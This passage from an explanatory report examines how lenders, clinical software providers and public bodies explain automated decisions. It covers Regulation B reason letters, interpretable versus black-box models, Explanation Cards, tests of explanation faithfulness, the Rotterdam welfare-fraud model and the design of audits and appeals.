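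The interpretation lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method finds the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares the applicant's points with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose that in the loan example these borderline applicants on average earn 4,500, have one year in the job and 0.75 missed payments, which gives them a score of 9 + 3 − 3 = 9.

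| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Gap from all applicants | Gap from borderline applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| Years in job | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −4 | −1 |

The first method gives short job tenure as the main reason, while the second puts income first and doesn't count job tenure as a reason at all. Both letters would be lawful, so the legal requirement to give the "principal" reasons doesn't resolve the disagreement between explanation methods. Under either method, a letter with only one reason would leave out the missed payment, even if that payment is a clerical error.

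A lawful reason can also be too vague to act on. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It could write "number of credit cards" both to an applicant with too few and to one with too many, and neither would know what to change. This vagueness also makes gaming harder, which protects the lender but hurts honest applicants.

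Appendix C also contains sample forms with standard reasons for a lender to tick. A lender that uses these forms properly satisfies the duty, and applicants can understand reasons like "income" more easily than a model's technical inputs. But the list may not include the factor the model used. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of how often they charge their phone, one of the behaviours that the app in the Kenyan experiment recorded. No standard reason describes this, and if the lender ticks the nearest one, the applicant may spend months trying to fix something that played no part in the decision. The lender has to write in the real factor, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment.

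The CFPB issued two circulars on these problems but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons. The second, from 2023, warned lenders against ticking a sample reason that does not reflect the real one.

The withdrawal did not change the duty, because Regulation B and its official interpretation are still in force. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency withdrew 67 documents at once because of a general policy against issuing guidance. In its notice, the agency did not dispute the content of any of them. But lenders have lost the clearest federal account of how the rule applies to AI, and some may wrongly conclude that using a black-box model now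 excuses them from giving reasons.

### British guidance and American rules for clinical software

Guidance from Britain's ICO on explaining AI decisions is not a binding code, and the ICO is reviewing it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make fully automated decisions, but they still have to tell people about significant ones, let them object and provide human review. The ICO advises organisations to be open by default and justify whatever they withhold. This makes cherry-picking harder, because an organisation has to record what it left out, but it also increases the chance that the organisation will reveal something that helps people cheat.

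In American health care, software that explains its recommendations can qualify for lighter regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so it does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this condition in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so the FDA still regulates an X-ray model that explains its results with a heat map.

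This condition encourages developers to show evidence that a doctor can check, such as a laboratory result or a passage from a treatment guideline. This kind of explanation has worked best against overreliance. But doctors may not review a recommendation even when they can, and a doctor with two minutes per patient may do no better with exempt software, which has also had less outside scrutiny.

### A proposal to accept less explainable models

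Strict rules on explanation could keep banks from using their most accurate models. In a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes waive their explainability standards. To qualify, a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fall only slightly short of the standard. Developers would first have to justify choosing a complex model, for example by comparing it with simpler ones under very different conditions.

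In exchange for a waiver, a bank would accept other controls:

- The bank and outside testers would frequently check that the model gives consistent outputs.
- Staff would monitor the model, and automatic "circuit breakers" would stop it in extreme situations.
- For uses with a large effect on customers or on the bank's safety, the bank would be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a fault.

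Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a higher floor under the results. Under the current international rules, known as Basel III, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 million and the bank's model gives 60 million, the bank has to use 72.5 million. With a floor of 85%, it would have to use 85 million, so a mistake in a model that nobody fully understands would do less damage.

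The floor works because it limits the harm without anyone having to understand the model. The other safeguards do less for loan applicants. A model that always deducts points for living in a certain postcode will pass every consistency test. A circuit breaker may stop a model that suddenly rejects everyone, but not one that wrongly rejects the same few people every day.

The proposal also assumes that complex models perform better, although Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which argue that they don't always. They also summarise international guidance for insurance supervisors, which is stricter for high-risk uses and suggests that insurers consider a simpler model when the available explanation tools are too limited.

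Consumer groups and data protection authorities give explanation a larger role. BEUC, an alliance of European consumer organisations, describes it in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) as the minimum that people need to detect mistakes and seek redress. BEUC adds that companies are less likely to use discriminatory criteria if they know they may have to disclose them. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) calls explainability a "sine qua non" (a necessary condition) for complying with the other data protection principles. The guidance is for EU institutions, not banks.

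On this view, a waiver weakens accountability because a customer can't challenge a reason that the bank itself doesn't know. The argument is convincing for errors in a single case, such as a wrongly recorded missed payment. It is weaker for discrimination, because regulators can test the model for that directly, with or without a waiver.

The two positions conflict less when the model makes no decisions about individuals. A capital model, for example, doesn't decide who gets a loan, so a stricter floor can reasonably replace part of the explanation. For lending, a financial supervisor can relax its own rules on models, but it can't waive an applicant's rights under the GDPR or Regulation B. A bank with a waiver would still have to explain each refusal, using methods that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge can be inaccurate.

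### What court cases show about bad explanations

CK's case shows how long it can take to correct a bad explanation. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. The ruling became final, but the agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already complied. She went back to court, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling. The contract at issue was worth €10 a month, and few people would pursue a refusal that far over such a sum.

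She also had an unusual advantage, because the explanation plainly contradicted the decision. Anyone can see, without testing the explanation's faithfulness, that something is wrong when a person with "very good" credit can't get a phone contract. If the agency had sent her a plausible but false reason, such as a recent change of address, she would have had little cause to doubt it. An authority could discover such an error by comparing the explanation with the model, but it would need staff able to do this. The court in Vienna had to bring in an expert, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that financial authorities will have to train their own staff to understand what firms submit.

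In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing a defendant, although the formula was secret. The court reasoned partly that the defendant could check the information used to calculate the score, and it required a written warning about the score's limits. Glenn Rodríguez's parole case shows the weakness of this reasoning. He found a mistake in his data, but this did not help him because he did not have the formula.

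## Ways to reduce the risks

Most safeguards reduce some of the risks, leave others unchanged and sometimes make one worse. If the parole board had used a published scorecard, for example, Glenn Rodríguez could have recalculated his score with the correct data and shown whether the error mattered. But the scorecard could still have been unfair, and a board member could still have misread it.

### Replacing the black box

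Using an inherently interpretable model prevents a mismatch between the explanation and the deployed model, because the reader sees the deployed model itself. The main drawback is lower accuracy. For data in tables, such as loan applications, generalised additive models (GAMs) are among the strongest interpretable options. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular type of GAM that can include terms for pairs of inputs as well as single inputs.

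*TabAbax* (2026) compares 99 methods on the 38 classification datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. The table below shows five of these methods. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average.

| Method | Type | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
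| LimiX-2 | Black box (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Black box (foundation model) | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| LightGBM | Black box (many decision trees) | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 1,070 | 32.1% |

These ratings imply that LightGBM, a standard choice in industry, would beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, usually by a small margin. LimiX-2 would beat the EBM on about 97 in 100. The last three rows are for combinations of several tuned models, which are harder to understand than a single model, but a single tuned EBM did almost as well (1,268).

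Choosing an interpretable model now means giving up more accuracy than it did until recently. In *TabArena* (2025), the best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. According to the figures in *TabAbax*, that gap is about 17% across all the benchmark's datasets. The most accurate methods are now foundation models, large neural networks that developers train in advance on many other tables. Rudin's doubts about whether black boxes are more accurate were easier to defend before these models appeared.

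However, a model that is accurate on a benchmark may become less accurate in use. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model with terms for every pair of inputs. On 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification. They then held back a region of cases from training and tested the model on it, which is similar to a bank lending to a kind of customer it had never served. On 18 of 22 datasets, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. They were testing their own model, and didn't include the new foundation models in this comparison.

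*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and shows nearly as much as a generalized additive model (GAM) would. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the GAM and 0.895 for a predictor built only from the black box's SHAP explanations. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random pair of cases correctly, for example by giving a borrower who defaults a higher risk than one who repays. But the SHAP predictor's AUC measures how much the explanations convey about the task as a whole, and explanations that do well on it could still give an individual applicant the wrong reason for a refusal.

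A bank therefore has to measure on its own data how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model, and it should try several methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no classification, which is what a lender needs. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train.

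For text, the best evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B. Adding a layer of readable concepts reduced their language models' performance by a small, fixed amount, even as they increased training compute a thousandfold. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison does not include the most capable language models, which are much larger.

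An interpretable model still carries several risks. Applicants can game a short formula, and competitors can easily copy it. Readers can mistake its weights for causes, and the data scientists who used a generalized additive model in Kaur and colleagues' study still missed faults in the data. An interpretable model can also be too detailed for the people who use it. With 20 inputs, a model like the one Dimitriadis and colleagues built has 20 curves and 190 terms for pairs of inputs, and few loan officers would read them all.

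Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Policy* that rules for high-risk uses should distinguish between interpretable models and post hoc explanations. They run a company that develops explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in the distinction, but it is useful because a regulator who asks only whether a system is "explainable" would accept either.

### Explanation Cards

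A deployer that keeps a complex model can tell readers the limits of its explanations. Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, on which the provider states what a reader can and can't conclude from an explanation.

The provider makes a card for a counterfactual by working out how far an applicant's data can change before the advice stops working. This is straightforward for a decision tree, which sorts applicants with a series of questions such as "Are your savings above 100?" Everyone who gives the same answers gets the same decision. The provider follows the branches that lead to the suggested outcome, and the answers on those branches define the limits within which the advice holds. Software can then put these limits into a text template.

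Günther and colleagues made such a card for the applicant in the German credit data who had no savings. It has four parts:

- **Decision and advice:** The system refused the loan and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks.
- **Where the advice holds:** Any larger amount will also do, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- **Caveat:** Changes in other inputs, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
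- **Similar applicants:** People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, the last part also shows that the tree uses age, which an applicant who suspects age discrimination would want to know.

Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual gives no information about how a complex model treats other cases unless it comes with a region where it holds. Without one, the model could approve the exact profile in the letter and refuse everyone who differs slightly from it. A region of any size makes the counterfactual mathematically informative, but applicants need one large enough to aim for, so the card gives the region's limits.

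Their card for SHAP is for the doctor in their heart disease example. The software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for age. It then varies each patient's age, runs the model again and draws two lines marking the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the effect of age from the chart. In the invented example of four types of patient from the section on misreading, being older adds 10 to the score of a patient without chest pain and subtracts 2 from the score of a patient with it. The lines would be far apart, so the doctor could see that the chart doesn't reliably show the effect of age.

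Nobody has yet published a test of these cards on readers. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, but they cite research by VanNostrand and colleagues which found that people understand counterfactuals that give a range better than those that give a single point. Günther and colleagues calculated the regions for counterfactuals only on single decision trees. The calculation is harder for a model with hundreds of trees, and the regions may be too small to be useful.

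The cards move responsibility from the reader to the provider, who has to find out whether saving more than the target could hurt applicants and tell them. If the bank writes that any income above 5,000 will do and then refuses someone who earns 5,500 and meets the card's other conditions, the applicant can point to a specific false statement. But the provider also writes the caveats, and one like "changes in other inputs may alter the decision" returns much of the risk to the applicant. A good card would list those inputs and how much each one can change.

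A card also adds text, which can overload the reader, and the limits it states reveal more of the decision rule to people who want to game or copy it. The card becomes wrong as soon as the bank changes its model, so it needs an expiry date.

### Testing explanations before and during use

A bank can catch outdated explanations by testing them on old cases after every update. It takes a sample of refused applications, makes the change that each explanation recommends and runs the changed applications through the deployed system, including any business rules. The system should now approve every one. In the earlier example, the bank raised the weight on missed payments to 6 without updating its explanation software. The software still recommends an income of 5,000, but the system would refuse the application at that income, so the test would reveal the error before anyone got a letter.

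Attributions need a different check, which is whether the SHAP values and the average score add up to the applicant's actual score. The old software gives 17 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 5, but the new formula gives 6 + 3 − 6 = 3, so this check also reveals the mismatch. It is weaker than replaying counterfactuals, because SHAP values can add up to the right total even when they attribute the score to the wrong inputs.

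Running the explanation method repeatedly tests whether an explanation is stable. A bank can explain the same loan refusal 20 times with different random seeds, and then again after tiny changes to the inputs. If the main reason is job tenure in 12 runs and income in 8, the bank should use a larger sample or report the two reasons as tied. To test whether the main reason would stay the same after retraining, the bank also has to retrain the model several times.

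An explanation can be stable because it hardly depends on the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and safeguards, includes a check for this. The tester replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, or scrambles its training data, and computes the explanation again. If the explanation looks much the same, it doesn't reflect what the model learned. Some methods for explaining decisions about images fail this check because they highlight the edges of objects whatever the model does.

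None of these checks involves a person reading the explanations. To find out how explanations affect decisions, the bank has to give its own loan officers a set of files that includes wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without. These should be closed cases, so that no applicant is harmed by a planted error. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 30% to 40%, the bank needs about 350 judgements of wrong recommendations with explanations and 350 without, for example from 70 officers who each judge ten wrong recommendations. If the bank relied on the model's natural errors instead of planting them, and the model were wrong in one file in 20, the trial would need 14,000 files.

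A small bank can't run a trial of that size, but several banks that buy the same software could share one. Even a small trial can reveal gross failures, such as a letter that most readers misunderstand. The bank should repeat the trial when it changes the model or the wording of its explanations, because staff who resisted the earlier errors may not notice new ones.

The people who run the tests may have reasons to go easy on the system. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that developers may choose auditors who depend on them for work, and that auditors may have to keep the problems they find secret. They suggest giving outside auditors whom the developer did not choose access to the system before deployment, and setting precise goals for the audit. A precise goal would be to check whether the deployed system approves people who follow its advice, because an auditor asked only whether the explanations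 are good could pass almost anything.

### Analysing the whole decision process

Even thorough tests of explanations can miss harms that have other causes. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In 2019, the model's selections led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations. After the city had stopped using the model, the news organisation Lighthouse Reports investigated it and found that it performed poorly and disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups.

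*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much explanations could have helped. It uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method in which the analyst maps who controls each part of a process and what information they get back. For each action, the analyst then asks what would happen if someone never took it, took it at the wrong time, stopped it too early or too late, or took it when it was unsafe.

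The researchers identified five ways the Rotterdam process could go wrong. They assumed that any explanations would be faithful and meaningful.

| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? | What else could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor or inappropriate input data | Not enough | Experts who judge which inputs are acceptable |
| Staff can't understand or correct the model's selections | Yes, partly | Fewer inputs |
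| Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | No | Telling them |
| Complaints come late or not at all | Yes, partly | Staff who help people complain |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | No | A check on how recently the city investigated someone |

Explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, and even those would have been hard to reduce because the model used 315 inputs, which form 49,455 possible pairs. One method produced counterfactuals that changed up to 70 inputs, too many for anyone to act on. Buszydlik and colleagues add that an interpretable model would not have solved the problem, because even a simple logistic regression is impossible to follow with 315 inputs.

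The researchers reasoned from published documents about what could happen and did not measure how often it did, so two hazards in five may not account for two-fifths of the harm. A hospital or bank might also face different hazards. The case is still good evidence that a deployer should map the process before deciding where explanations are worth the money. For example, the last hazard in the table needs one extra check by a member of staff, and a better SHAP chart would not reduce it.

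### Appeals, outcome audits and human review

An appeal lets someone correct a decision without understanding the model. If a bank refuses an applicant over a missed payment and the applicant can prove that the record is wrong, the bank only has to fix it and run the formula again. But people who depend on a decision-maker may be afraid to complain, as Buszydlik and colleagues point out about welfare recipients. People also need to know which record to dispute, so appealing without being given a reason is largely guesswork. Appeals work best when the decision comes with a short explanation that names the facts behind it.

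An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened later, for example to measure how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group, and it does not depend on anyone complaining. For fraud, the fairest comparison is with people chosen at random. If investigators find fraud in 6% of the model's selections and 5% of random ones, the model adds little, however sensible its explanations look. Random selection also gives the next model better training data. Rotterdam's training data came from cases that experts had picked, which probably overrepresented some groups.

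Lenders have a harder problem, because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A bank can get some evidence by approving a small random share of applicants just below its threshold, but it loses money when they default and learns nothing about people with much lower scores. Individual applicants also can't learn from an audit what went wrong in their own case.

Someone also has to carry out the audit. Rotterdam developed tools to measure whether its model treated groups differently, but the staff who ran the model never used them. The city's Court of Audit found that nobody had clear responsibility for the system as a whole.

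Staff in Rotterdam were also supposed to review and filter the model's selections, but the city still carried out many investigations based on its scores. Making reviewers decide before they see the model's output can reduce overreliance, but it takes longer and sometimes makes decisions less accurate. A reviewer who sees only the score and its explanation has little basis for disagreeing with the model. Reviewers are most useful when they have information it lacks, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, and the authority to overrule it.

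### A plan for the loan example

The bank in the loan example already has an interpretable model, so it doesn't need surrogates or approximate attributions. It still has to decide who sees which information about the refused applicant, whose missed payment may be a clerical error.

| Recipient | What they receive | What they need it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | The records that decided the case, the routes to approval with their limits, and how to appeal | Correcting a mistake or applying again |
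| Loan officer | The source documents for any record that would reverse the decision by itself | Catching errors before the letter goes out |
| Auditor | The formula, its past versions, the business rules, and every decision and letter | Finding patterns that no single case reveals |

The loan officer sees the case first. Removing the missed payment would reverse the refusal, so the software prompts the officer to check that payment against the original bank record. It doesn't show SHAP values, because the largest, −6 for job tenure, would draw attention to a fact that is easy to confirm and away from the missed payment, which may be an error. If ten files a day each need a two-minute check, the officer spends 20 minutes a day on them. The officer also records the reason for any decision that departs from the score, so the letter can give the real reason.

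If the record appears correct, the applicant gets a letter. It starts with the missed payment, its date and how to dispute it, because the applicant may know something missing from the bank's records. It then gives the other two routes to approval, with limits like those on an Explanation Card: "An income of 5,000 is enough if you stay in your present job and miss no more payments. If you change jobs, you will need 6,500. We will honour these figures for applications in the next twelve months." The promise protects the applicant if the bank changes its formula during that time. Twelve months is too short for the job tenure route, which takes sixteen, so the bank should extend the promise or warn the applicant that this route may change.

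The letter leaves out the weights and the comparison with the average applicant, but the applicant can request both. The bank loses little by sharing them if it verifies income with employers and payments with other lenders. The bank still keeps secret the signs it uses to detect borrowed deposits.

A regulator appoints the auditor, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the bank for work, and the auditor receives much more information, in confidence. With the formula and the letters, the auditor can test whether applicants who followed the advice would be approved, and check whether the bank mentions some routes to approval only to certain groups. The auditor can also use records of appeals and overrides to see whether the officers are catching errors. If the auditor finds that 30 of 1,000 letters gave an income target that the deployed formula would refuse, the bank can identify those 30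 people, correct the advice and honour the original target for anyone who has already reached it.
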